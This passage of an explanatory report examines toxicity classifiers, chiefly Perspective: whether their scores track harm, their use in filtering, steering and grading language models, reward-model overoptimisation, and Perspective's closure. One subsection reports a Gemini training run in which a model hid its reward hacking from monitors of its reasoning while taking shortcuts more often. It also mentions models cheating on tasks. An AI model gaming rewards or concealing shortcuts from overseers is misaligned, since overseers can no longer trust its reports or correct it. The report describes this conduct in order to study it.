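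The effects also don't grow in proportion to the number of posts. Pushing down 85 posts a day changed people's feelings about as much as adding 11. The intervals are wide enough that the two effects could differ moderately, but a site that assumed every hostile post does the same damage would badly misestimate the total harm. Engagement didn't change significantly in either experiment.

Piccardi and colleagues thus check outcomes against a score for something other than toxicity. Their results show that a score built around a particular harm, hostility between parties, can track that harm. The study doesn't establish whether Perspective's toxicity score would have done as well, but one could test this by scoring the same posts with both.

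### Violence against refugees

The evidence linking scores to physical harm comes from a study of a German law. From January 2018, the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) threatened large platforms with fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts promptly after users reported them. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024) used Perspective to score German tweets that contained the word for "refugee". Among the quarter of users who had written the most toxic tweets before the law, the average score fell by 19% relative to the overall mean. Among followers of the far-right party AfD, it fell by 5%. The researchers could collect only tweets that had not been deleted, so the decline reflects both deletions and a change in what people wrote.

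They then turned to 10,080 attacks on refugees and their homes between 2016 and 2019, most of them damage to property. If online hatred contributes to attacks, the law should have reduced them most where many people followed the AfD on Facebook. It did, though modestly, with attacks falling a further 1% for each standard deviation increase in a municipality's AfD followers per head. Before the law, attacks had followed similar trends in places with many and few followers, which makes it less likely that they would have fallen faster in the AfD's strongholds anyway. A separate comparison with a weighted average of other countries suggests that the law reduced violent hate crimes in Germany by about 250 a year.

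The analysis does not link any attack to the score of a particular text. The scores come from Twitter, while the number of AfD followers comes from Facebook. The study shows that a law which lowered scores also lowered violence, but not whether a tweet scored 0.8 is more dangerous than one scored 0.4.

The fall in attacks was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one person, and surveys found no improvement in attitudes to refugees. Jiménez Durán and colleagues infer that the law made it harder to organise attacks. But a message that organises an attack may be polite. "Eight o'clock behind the station, bring the others" would get a low toxicity score. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, suggest that language models could soften the wording of hateful posts so that platforms needn't remove them. This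 would lower the scores, but it might do little to prevent attacks if attackers use the posts mainly to find each other.

The law offers another test of whether toxicity drives people away. Jiménez Durán and colleagues estimate that the regulated platforms gained 8.1% more users in Germany than they would have without it. Hiding toxic posts made existing users spend less time, but people may be more willing to join a platform with less abuse and still spend less time there. The estimate depends on using Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia as the unregulated comparison, and these are not much like Facebook. Rizzi and Stalinski (2025), in *Toxic Content and Engagement*, warn instead that regulation pushes users towards less regulated spaces. Both could happen, since regulation may attract some people and push others away.

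### Harm that a single score cannot register

A schoolteacher posts an opinion about a local election, and over the weekend 300 strangers each send her some version of "Does your headmaster know you think this?" By Monday she is afraid to go to work, though Perspective might score each message 0.1.

If 300 messages to one teacher each score below 0.3, a site with a threshold of 0.8 does nothing, and lowering the threshold to 0.3 changes nothing. A better classifier of single texts wouldn't help either, because the harm depends on how many messages reach one person, and that information isn't in the text. If the same messages went to 300 different teachers, the texts and scores would be the same, but most of the teachers would shrug them off. The same problem arises when one sender writes a mild message to an ex-partner every day for a year.

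The studies above don't measure this kind of harm. Most of the editors in Smirnov and colleagues' data had received a single toxic comment, and when an editor had received several, the researchers picked one at random. The browser experiments varied the share of high-scoring text in a feed and didn't track what each person received.

A site could study whether many mild messages harm people by recording, for each user and week, the number of messages from strangers, the number of different senders and the highest toxicity score among the messages. It could then compare people with the same highest score but very different numbers of messages. If those who get 300 mild messages leave or report distress more often than those who get three, the message count helps predict harm in a way the scores don't, and the site should raise an alarm when the count jumps.

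Other harms don't show in the text. A photograph's caption may be harmless to everyone except a woman who recognises her front door in the picture. Some people may decide never to post after reading how others are treated, and a study of active users can't include them.

### Designing an outcome check

A site can start with its own records to check whether its scores track harm. It should write down the outcome, the time span and the comparison before looking at the results, because if it tests twenty outcomes, at least one will usually appear to show an effect by chance. It also needs about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in departures from 10% to 12%.

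Several bands of scores are more informative than a single threshold because they show whether harm tends to rise with the score. Within each band, the site should compare people in similar situations. If it already removes comments scored above 0.8, it can also compare people who were sent comments scored just below 0.8 with people who were sent comments scored just above it. The comments are nearly alike, so a difference between the two groups probably comes from the removal.

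Suppose the people who run a gardening forum are worried about losing newcomers. They examine the first reply to each newcomer's first post and count the newcomer as lost if they don't post again within 60 days. Moderators removed some newcomers' first posts, usually because they were advertisements. These newcomers attract insults and tend to leave whatever replies they get, so the people running the forum analyze them separately.

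| Score of the first reply | Newcomers | Lost, all | Lost, first post kept | Lost, first post removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.2 | 10,000 | 44% | 40% of 9,000 | 80% of 1,000 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 1,000 | 56% | 49% of 800 | 85% of 200 |
| Above 0.8 | 1,000 | 66% | 48% of 500 | 84% of 500 |

The column for all newcomers overstates how closely the score is tied to losses. Losses rise steadily with the score and are 22 points higher in the highest band than in the lowest, but much of that gap comes from the advertisers, who make up half of the highest band and a tenth of the lowest. Among newcomers in the same situation, the gap is 8 points if the forum kept the first post and 4 if it removed it. Weighting the two cases equally gives an average gap of 6 points, with a 95% interval from 3 to 9.

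The two upper bands hardly differ once the forum separates the advertisers. A reply scored 0.6 seems to do as much damage as one scored 0.9, though the samples are too small to rule out a difference of 4 or 5 points. In the middle band, the moderators find few insults but a lot of condescension, such as "Maybe try a houseplant first."

Disputes and other differences could still distort the remaining gap, so the forum runs an experiment. For the next 4,000 newcomers whose first reply scores above 0.5, it hides the reply from a randomly chosen half. Of those who see the reply, 61% leave, compared with 55% of those who don't, a difference of 6 points with an interval from 3 to 9. Some newcomers in the second group get no other reply, which may discourage them too, so the damage compared with a friendly reply is probably larger than 6 points. To check, the forum could also hide some friendly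 replies at random.

The forum also sends a short questionnaire to the newcomers who stayed, and half of them answer. Among those who saw the reply, 12% say they dread opening responses to their posts, compared with 7% of those for whom the forum hid it. All of these people count as unharmed in the departure records because they stayed.

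## Using the score to filter data, train models and grade them

The gardening forum only measured the scores of its replies, and none of its members was trying to lower them. Developers of language models do try to lower scores. They discard training text that scores high, steer a model towards text that scores low, and present a low average as evidence that the finished model is safe. Once developers minimise the score, the texts that score lowest include harmful ones that the classifier misses.

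### Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's law* is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975 while writing about British monetary policy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trace the modern wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

The simplest mechanism behind the law is selection among inaccurate scores. Suppose a model writes 100 replies to a message and a program keeps the one with the lowest toxicity score. That reply may score low because it is harmless or because the classifier underestimates its toxicity, and the lowest of 100 scores is usually low for both reasons.

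Let t be a reply's true toxicity and e the classifier's error, each measured from its average on a scale with no upper or lower limit. The score is

s = t + e

Assume that t and e are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. Among all replies with a given score s, the average of t and the average of e must add up to s:

E[t | s] + E[e | s] = s

Since t and e have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, these two averages are equal, so

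E[t | s] = s / 2

On average, then, half of an apparent gain from selection is real. If t and e each have a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of 100 scores is about 3.5 points below average, but that reply's true toxicity is only about 1.8 points below. For unequal variances, the real share of the gain is

Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(e))

so if the error variance is a quarter of the true variance, 80% of the gain is real.

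In this simple case the score exaggerates the gain, but stricter selection still always helps. It may stop helping when optimisation reaches texts unlike those the classifier was trained on. In newspaper comments, courteous wording usually goes with goodwill, so a classifier can do well by giving courteous comments low scores. A program that searches for ever lower scores may then produce "With your background, I'd aim for something less demanding", which is courteous but shows no goodwill. Beyond that point, a lower score can mean a worse text. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the classifier learns to rate longer answers higher, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anybody wants.

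### Filtering the training text

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web, so filtering that text limits what the model can learn.

Much of the early work on this used a test from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's range, and cut each sentence in half. A model continues the first half, called the prompt, 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. Perspective then scores the continuations. The main figure is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest model, produced such a continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the non-toxic ones.

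Gehman and colleagues also trained the smaller model GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents, which lowered its figure for non-toxic prompts from 48% to 23%. Training it further on toxic documents instead raised the figure to 77%.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective scores to make filtered versions of C4, a large collection of web pages. They then trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on each version.

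| Documents dropped | Documents kept | Non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation | Toxic prompts with a toxic continuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

The strictest filter made the model about as bad at predicting text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The filtered model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Some of this decline may come from having less training text, and training a model on a random 22% of the documents would show how much.

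The damage was also uneven. The model's loss in predicting the next word rose by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on those most likely to be. It rose more on text about actresses than on text about male actors, and more on text about ethnic minorities than on text about European Americans. It also rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, as expected from a classifier that overrates the dialect's toxicity. Only 0.07% of the documents in C4 were in that dialect to begin with, so the model had few other examples to learn from.

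A model trained on less abuse may also be worse at recognising it. Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity detector on their models' internal representations, and its F1 score fell from 0.78 to 0.73 when the model had been trained on the most strictly filtered text.

### Steering what a model writes

Developers can also intervene while the model generates text, without changing the training text. The crudest method is to ban a list of words. Another is to generate several continuations and keep the one with the lowest toxicity score. PPLM, a method from 2020, adjusts the model's internal state before each word, using a toxicity classifier that takes that state as input.

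In Gehman and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, banning swearwords and slurs lowered the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation only from 48% to 43%, while PPLM lowered it to 17%. PPLM took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2, so the researchers generated only ten per prompt. This may make PPLM look more effective than it is, because fewer continuations give fewer chances for a toxic one to appear. Welbl and colleagues combined PPLM with the strictest training filter and selection among up to four continuations. Toxic continuations then appeared for 1% of the non-toxic prompts and 8% of the toxic ones.

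*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured how such methods change a model's *perplexity* on harmless text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so a higher value means that the model predicts the text less well. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities.

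Xu and colleagues compared pairs of tweets with the same content, one in White-aligned English and one in African American English. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English tweets. They then applied increasing strengths of GeDi, a method that uses a second, smaller model to shift GPT-2's word probabilities. At the strongest setting in the comparison, the ratio was almost 400. A model with that ratio can hardly predict the dialect, though perplexity grows exponentially with the loss, so the ratio doesn't mean the text is 400 times worse.

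Crowd-workers saw the effect too when they compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 tweets with those of the original GPT-2. They found less toxicity with every detoxification method, but the detoxified models stayed on topic less often, especially when the tweet was in African American English. People who write in the dialect therefore get worse continuations, and may have to change how they write to get good ones.

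Perplexity and loss can also miss a heavy bias, as Welbl and colleagues prove for filters that select among finished texts. If every text has at least a chance ε of passing the filter, the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most

−ln(ε) / n

A filter that blocks 99% of texts about women and nothing else would raise the loss on a 500-token text about women by at most 4.6/500, or 0.009, per token. Few developers would notice that rise, yet the system would almost stop writing about women. A large rise in loss is evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out, so somebody has to count what the system produces.

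*SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) describes a more recent and more selective method, for models that read images as well as text. It computes a ROC AUC, *a*, for how well each neuron, a single unit of the network, separates toxic from safe examples. If *a* is above a chosen threshold, the method multiplies the neuron's activity by 2(1 − *a*), so a neuron with an AUC of 0.9 keeps a fifth of its activity. The share of harmful answers fell from 45.0% to 4.5%.

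The researchers used GPT-4 to judge which answers were harmful, with people checking its judgments, and used Perspective's score only as an additional measure. This is better than grading with Perspective alone. But GPT-4 also helped pick the toxic images the researchers used to identify the neurons, so its blind spots could affect both the method and the grade wherever the human checks didn't catch them.

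### Rewarding low scores

In reinforcement learning, a model writes an answer, a second program gives it a reward, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. If lower toxicity scores earn higher rewards, training adjusts the model to the classifier's scores thousands of times. This changes what the model writes, whereas selection only chooses among texts it already writes, so reinforcement learning can produce text much less like the comments the classifier was trained on.

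The best evidence on how this goes wrong comes from *reward models*, which are classifiers trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. Measuring people's preferences at every stage of training would be very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, and optimised a language model to score highly on each small model. During optimisation, the small model's score kept rising, but the gold model's score rose at first and then fell.

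When the researchers simply picked the best of n answers, the gain in the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the optimised model's distribution of answers differs from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the size of the small reward model and its training data. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gain rose and fell in a similar way but followed a slightly different formula.

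More labels and larger reward models raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, the reward models were hardly better than guessing. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in this experiment the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out part of the problem because it treats the gold model's labels as the truth. Real labels can also differ from what people want, as toxicity ratings can differ from harm.

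*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit those results. Correcting for answer length, a known weakness of such training, did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, which suggests that removing one shortcut leaves others.

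Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimisation a developer can afford with more labels. They proved that in a simplified model the greatest real gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. The logarithm makes labels a slow remedy. Taken literally, the formula means that somebody with 1,000 comparisons needs 1,000⁴, or a trillion, to double the gain.

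Aouad and colleagues tested this with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the square root is less certain than the sharp slowdown in gains. The formula also suggests that K should grow with log M, because a smaller K wastes some of the labels and a larger one risks optimising the reward model's errors.

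Averaging several reward models, or lowering the reward where the estimate is uncertain, reduces the problem. Aouad and colleagues cite work on both methods, including a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues, but one of the studies of averaging concluded that it does not eliminate the problem. Training on more varied tasks may not solve it either. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, including pursuing the reward itself.

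### A penalty that changed the wording

Google found that optimisation changed what one model wrote about its behaviour more than it changed the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces before it answers. A shortcut means getting the reward without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that only passes the tests.

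Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. They would also have missed the shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them, whose share rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

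In a comparable run, Google kept the penalty from acting on the reasoning, and the amount of open discussion stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other systems.

A toxicity penalty could fail in the same way. It would remove the insults, because the classifier recognises them, but the contempt could remain in politer words. The frequency of insults would then be a poor measure of success, just as the frequency of shortcut terms was.

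The tendency to take shortcuts varies between language models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Google's case is a good reason to measure such improvements by checking the finished work rather than the model's account of it.

### Grading the result

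Perspective also became the usual tool for grading models. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google model, used it with Gehman and colleagues' prompts, and warned that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would be a serious problem for many applications. At rates that low, Perspective's own errors matter a great deal.

Judging a model by the worst of 25 continuations increases the effect of Perspective's false positives. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, but Perspective wrongly gives 2% of its continuations a score of 0.5 or more. The chance that at least one of 25 gets such a score is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%, so the model would appear to produce toxic text for four in ten prompts.

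The classifier is also less accurate on machine-written text. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents and 100 texts by GPT-2 themselves, and their judgements had a correlation with Perspective's scores of 0.83 for the web documents and 0.65 for the GPT-2 texts. Welbl and colleagues noticed that cutting continuations short after a fixed number of tokens can leave part of a word that the classifier scores as an obscenity, such as the first three letters of "assume".

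Welbl and colleagues therefore had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model. The methods that did better on Perspective's scores generally did better with the raters too. But after strong detoxification, raters judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

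Detoxification can succeed and still produce this result. Suppose 1,000 of a model's continuations get high scores, and 900 of them are toxic and 100 harmless. A good method removes 98% of the toxic ones and half of the harmless ones, which leaves 18 toxic and 50 harmless. Nearly three-quarters of the remaining high scores are then false positives. But the result also shows that the score is becoming less useful as a target. Further effort would go mostly into removing those 50 harmless texts, many of which would be about gay people.

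The scores were also misleading in a comparison between dialects. When prompted with tweets, the strictly filtered model wrote text that Perspective scored as toxic for 22% of the tweets in African American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. Human raters found hardly any toxicity in either case (0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1) and no clear difference.

### One classifier for labels, filter and grade

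These errors are hardest to notice when the same classifier is used at several stages. Hartmann and colleagues describe how researchers used Perspective's scores to label training data, trained classifiers and detoxification methods on those labels, and then graded the results with Perspective. If Perspective wrongly scores a harmless sentence about a gay couple as toxic, the filter removes the sentence and the model learns to avoid others like it. Perspective then gives the model a better score for avoiding them, so the evaluation doesn't reveal the error.

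The earlier derivation shows how much a second grader helps. Suppose a program selects texts by the score s, as before, and another classifier with the same error variance grades them. If the correlation between the two classifiers' errors is ρ, then for an apparent gain of s,

real gain = s / 2

gain according to the second grader = (1 + ρ) s / 2

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the second grader measures the gain correctly on average. If the same classifier does both jobs, ρ is 1 and the measured gain is twice the real one. If ρ is 0.5, the measured gain is 50% too high.

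Grading with a different classifier doesn't guarantee an independent check. Welbl and colleagues were careful to select continuations with their own classifier and grade them with Perspective. But they trained their classifier on Civil Comments, whose labels come from the same kind of rating question as Perspective's, so the two probably share some mistakes. For the training text, they used Perspective as both filter and grader, explaining that it most closely matched the target of the evaluation. That is a sensible way to test how far filtering can lower the score, but only the human ratings could show how much of the improvement was real.

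Using a language model as the classifier doesn't remove the circularity. If the same model writes the labels, provides the reward and judges the outcome, ρ is again close to 1.

### The case for using scores anyway

Nobody could do this work by hand. Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered collection had about 365 million documents. A person judging one every ten seconds would need around 500 working years, and much of the text would be vile. Gehman and colleagues gave a similar reason for using Perspective, since their analysis covered at least 80 gigabytes of text.

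The scores also worked for gross abuse. Human raters in both detoxification studies found less toxicity after every, or nearly every, kind of treatment, even though the classifiers were mediocre by current standards. A developer whose model insults one user in ten benefits a lot from a crude filter, because most of what it catches then really is abuse. As abuse becomes rarer, the benefit shrinks, but the filter still catches as much harmless text as before, or more.

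The drawbacks of filtering depend partly on how it is done. In Welbl and colleagues' tests, dropping only documents that scored above 0.2 kept 85% of the text and achieved more than half of the strictest filter's improvement on non-toxic prompts. They also stress that a less biased classifier might avoid much of the trade-off. The evidence is therefore against extreme settings and against treating the score as proof of success, but not against scoring training data at all.

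### What laboratories use now

Large developers now assess much more than offensive wording. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon examines whether the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or manipulate people. It also covers loss of human control over the model, cheating on tasks, and attempts to get round the safeguards. Outside organisations carry out parts of the testing. Apollo Research has announced a pilot in which its evaluators work inside OpenAI.

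A toxicity score would be little use for most of this, because instructions for breaking into a hospital's computers can be clear and polite. Wang and colleagues' test already reflected the change, with categories such as fraud and malware alongside hate speech.

Hartmann and colleagues describe two common replacements that classify individual texts. OpenAI offers a free moderation service with thirteen fixed categories. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma take a written policy as input along with the text, so a developer can change the definition without training a new classifier. The non-profit MLCommons maintains AILuminate, a public safety benchmark for comparing whole models, which has numbered versions.

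A written policy improves on a single toxicity score because it can cover harms that the score would miss. But a guard model is still trained to approximate somebody's judgement, so training against its outputs for long enough is likely to produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found.

### Keeping a target honest

Developers who optimise against a score need a second classifier for grading, one that had no part in the filtering, steering or reward. Its training labels should come from different raters, preferably answering a different question. Developers can estimate ρ, the correlation between the two classifiers' errors, by having people rate a few hundred texts and checking whether both classifiers misjudge the same ones.

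People should also read samples at every stage, because each stage hides different errors:

- After filtering, read some of the discarded documents as well as the ones kept. Only the discarded ones show whether the filter is removing a dialect or a subject.
- After steering or reinforcement learning, read outputs from the whole range of scores. Polite cruelty will be among the low ones.
- Before release, have people from the groups that the classifier misjudges try the model in their own words, and compare the quality of its answers as well as their toxicity.

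Even if none of 300 sampled outputs is toxic, the true rate could be as high as 1%, the level that *GLaM* considered a serious problem.

Finally, developers should decide before training starts when to stop, because a falling toxicity score makes it tempting to continue. In the invented training run below, people rate 1,000 outputs at each of four points.

| Training steps | Flagged by the classifier used as reward | Toxic according to people | Answers the question |
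| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 8% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 4% | 93% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 3% | 90% |
| 4,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 78% |

The rule is to keep the last version that people rated clearly less toxic than the one before it, without a clear drop in usefulness, which here is the version after 1,000 steps. Over the next 1,000 steps, the share of outputs the classifier flags falls by another three-quarters. But the fall in toxicity as rated by people, from 4% to 3%, could be chance, and the three-point loss in usefulness probably isn't. After 4,000 steps, the classifier flags one output in a thousand, but people still rate 30 in a thousand as toxic, and more than a fifth of the answers no longer address the question.

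## Keeping scores comparable and replacing a classifier

Comparing a model before and after training, or a forum this year and last, assumes that the score meant the same thing both times. That assumption is often wrong, because a classifier can change while keeping the same name. Everyone who relies on Perspective will also have to switch to something else on 31 December 2026. Both problems call for much the same work, which is to score the same texts with the old and new classifiers and have people read some of them.

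### How a score changes under the same name

Retraining is the obvious reason the same comment gets a different score, because the builders add data and the model's weights change. If a language model does the scoring, rewording its prompt can also change the score.

Scores can also drift when the classifier hasn't changed. Suppose players on a gaming forum start calling weak teammates "tutorials". A classifier trained before then won't flag this use of the word, so it misses more abuse every month and the forum seems to get friendlier. A change in the mix of texts can be similarly misleading, as may have happened when tweets about Donald Trump helped raise the measured incivility of Congress.

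Keeping old texts makes it possible to separate a change in the classifier from a change in the comments. Suppose a site flagged 10% of its comments last year and 7% this year. It runs this year's model on last year's comments, and the model flags only 6% of them. Then

7% − 10% = (7% − 6%) + (6% − 10%)

The first bracket compares the two years' comments using one model, and the second compares the two models on one year's comments. Retraining lowered the figure by four points, while the comments got one point worse. Without the old comments, the site would have announced an improvement. But the site needs new human ratings to find out that the model misses "tutorials", because nobody used that insult in the old comments.

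### An unchanged model climbs twelve places

Jigsaw retrained Perspective often and told users that it could not announce every update. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on published results. In February 2023 they rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores were more than two years old. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. The paper reports a 49% net fall in toxic prompts, but its counts (21,744 before and 11,676 after) give 46%. The dataset's full sentences were originally spread evenly over Perspective's range, but after rescoring about 5,200 were in the top quarter of that range and 48,600 in the bottom quarter.

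Many of the largest score changes look like corrections. The score for "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" fell from 0.87 to 0.01 (*semen* is Indonesian for cement). The score for the opening of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for one containing "bullshitters" rose from 0.10 to 0.78. The newer version of Perspective was therefore probably the better classifier, but its scores were no longer comparable with the old ones.

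Changes to Perspective caused trouble for HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford that ranked 37 language models. HELM scored each model's outputs once, when the model joined, and kept the result. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. OpenAI's text-curie-001 had ranked 35th, with 10.7% of its outputs rated toxic. Under the newer version of Perspective, 9.0% of the same outputs were rated toxic, which moved the model to 23rd. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places because other models overtook it. In all, 13 models got a new figure and 24 changed rank.

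The ranks make the effect look larger than it is. A difference of 1.7 percentage points amounted to twelve places because many models in the middle of the table had similar scores, while the least toxic models hardly changed rank. With about 1,000 prompts, sampling error alone can be nearly as large as that difference.

Mixing old and new scores in one study can do more damage. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the output of UDDIA, a detoxification method published only a few months earlier. Its average worst-case toxicity (the highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged across prompts) fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Another team that scored its own method with the newer version of Perspective but copied UDDIA's published figure could have reported a nonexistent improvement of almost ten percentage points.

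Rescoring only the continuations creates a different error. Researchers usually report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately. If they keep the 2020 labels for the prompts, the toxic group still contains sentences about football clubs and arthropods. These seldom lead a model to produce abuse, so every model looks safer than it should.

Even scores from the same version of Perspective may not be comparable. Gehman and colleagues used the score for the whole text, while HELM used the score for the first section that Perspective identified.

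Pozzobon and colleagues advise benchmark maintainers to keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If the control scores change, all the earlier models need rescoring. Authors should publish their models' outputs and the date they were scored, so that others can rescore them.

### The closure of Perspective

That advice works only while the service is running. In its closure notice, Jigsaw explains that AI capabilities have evolved and that "there is now less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". It stopped accepting access requests in February 2026. It offers no migration help and mentions only that various tools inspired by Perspective are available.

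After 31 December 2026, nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective. Researchers won't be able to add a language model released in 2027 to the older rankings or check a suspicious score in an old paper. Those who want to repeat the experiment on filtered feeds and mental health will need a different filter, so they won't be able to replicate it exactly. Earlier versions of Perspective were already unavailable, since users could never choose which version scored their text.

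Hartmann and colleagues have preserved some of Perspective's scores. They sent 77 public datasets to Perspective between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and released the six production scores for 5.9 million texts, including nearly two million from Civil Comments. Most of the failed queries were in languages that Perspective doesn't support. Because the service gives no version number, they recorded the time of each query instead. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, so users have to fetch those from the original datasets, and some posts may have disappeared.

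Anyone can run a new classifier on these texts and compare its scores with Perspective's. But the archived scores date from the summer of 2026, so they can't be used to interpret a score from 2019. A site whose comments don't resemble the archived texts will also learn little from the comparison about where to set its own threshold.

In the survey that accompanies the archive, Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much research is affected. They searched three bibliographic databases, obtained 397 papers and found that 229 used Perspective. They added another 12 by following citations. One person sorted the papers by hand, with a language model as a check, and the two agreed on the type of use in only 80% of cases. The total of 241 is more reliable than the breakdown by type, but it is probably too low because they could not obtain 57 papers.

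### Ten requirements for a successor

Hartmann and colleagues draw on Perspective's failures to derive ten requirements for any tool that researchers use as a common measure. The first five are technical and the rest concern governance.

| Requirement | What the builders should do |
| --- | --- |
| Reproducibility | Give each version a citable number and tie every result to it |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where that stops applying |
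| Contextuality | Accept the speaker, the target and earlier messages as input |
| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Test and report each language separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source, free of any one company and separate from what it grades |
| Transparency | Open the weights, training data and rating instructions to outsiders |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected and record their disagreements |
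| Accountability | Publish outside audits and what changed because of them |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder's exit ends the service |

Some of these conflict. A tool that takes the speaker, the target and the conversation as input has to handle more personal data, much of it about people who already receive abuse. Funding is harder still, because research grants end long before a classifier goes out of use, and Hartmann and colleagues don't estimate what their proposal would cost. They do cite Dynabench, a platform for testing language models, as a precedent for surviving a founder's departure. It began inside Meta and moved to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022.

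The list also lacks an outcome check. For validity, builders have to document the construct and its limits, and for uncertainty, they have to provide a score that tracks agreement among raters. A classifier could meet all ten requirements and still give a low score to a message that keeps its target awake at night.

Hartmann and colleagues add that they may have underrated the places where Perspective worked well. Jigsaw's openness made Perspective's faults unusually visible, so a replacement may have fewer known faults only because fewer people have looked for them.

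### What the replacements measure

By late 2026 a site or researcher leaving Perspective can choose from four main kinds of replacement:

| Replacement | Where the definition comes from | Can users fix the version? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detoxify | Jigsaw, through its public training data | Yes, by keeping a copy of the model |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Thirteen categories written by OpenAI | Yes, while OpenAI offers a dated version |
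| Guard models with open weights | The model's training and a written policy | Yes, by keeping both the model and the policy |
| General language model as judge | Mostly the user's prompt | Only if users can download the model |

**Detoxify** is the classifier most similar to Perspective. Its developers trained it on the data from Jigsaw's three public competitions, so it relies on Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and many of the same raters' judgements. They warn in the documentation that it tends to score swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. Its similarity to Perspective makes it a reasonable choice for continuing an old series of measurements, but a poor one for avoiding Perspective's faults. If the two agree on a comment, that isn't much evidence that either is right.

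Scores from different toxicity classifiers aren't interchangeable. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 on Detoxify in one browser experiment and 0.33 on Perspective in another. They would have to score the same posts with both classifiers to know whether the two filters were equally strict.

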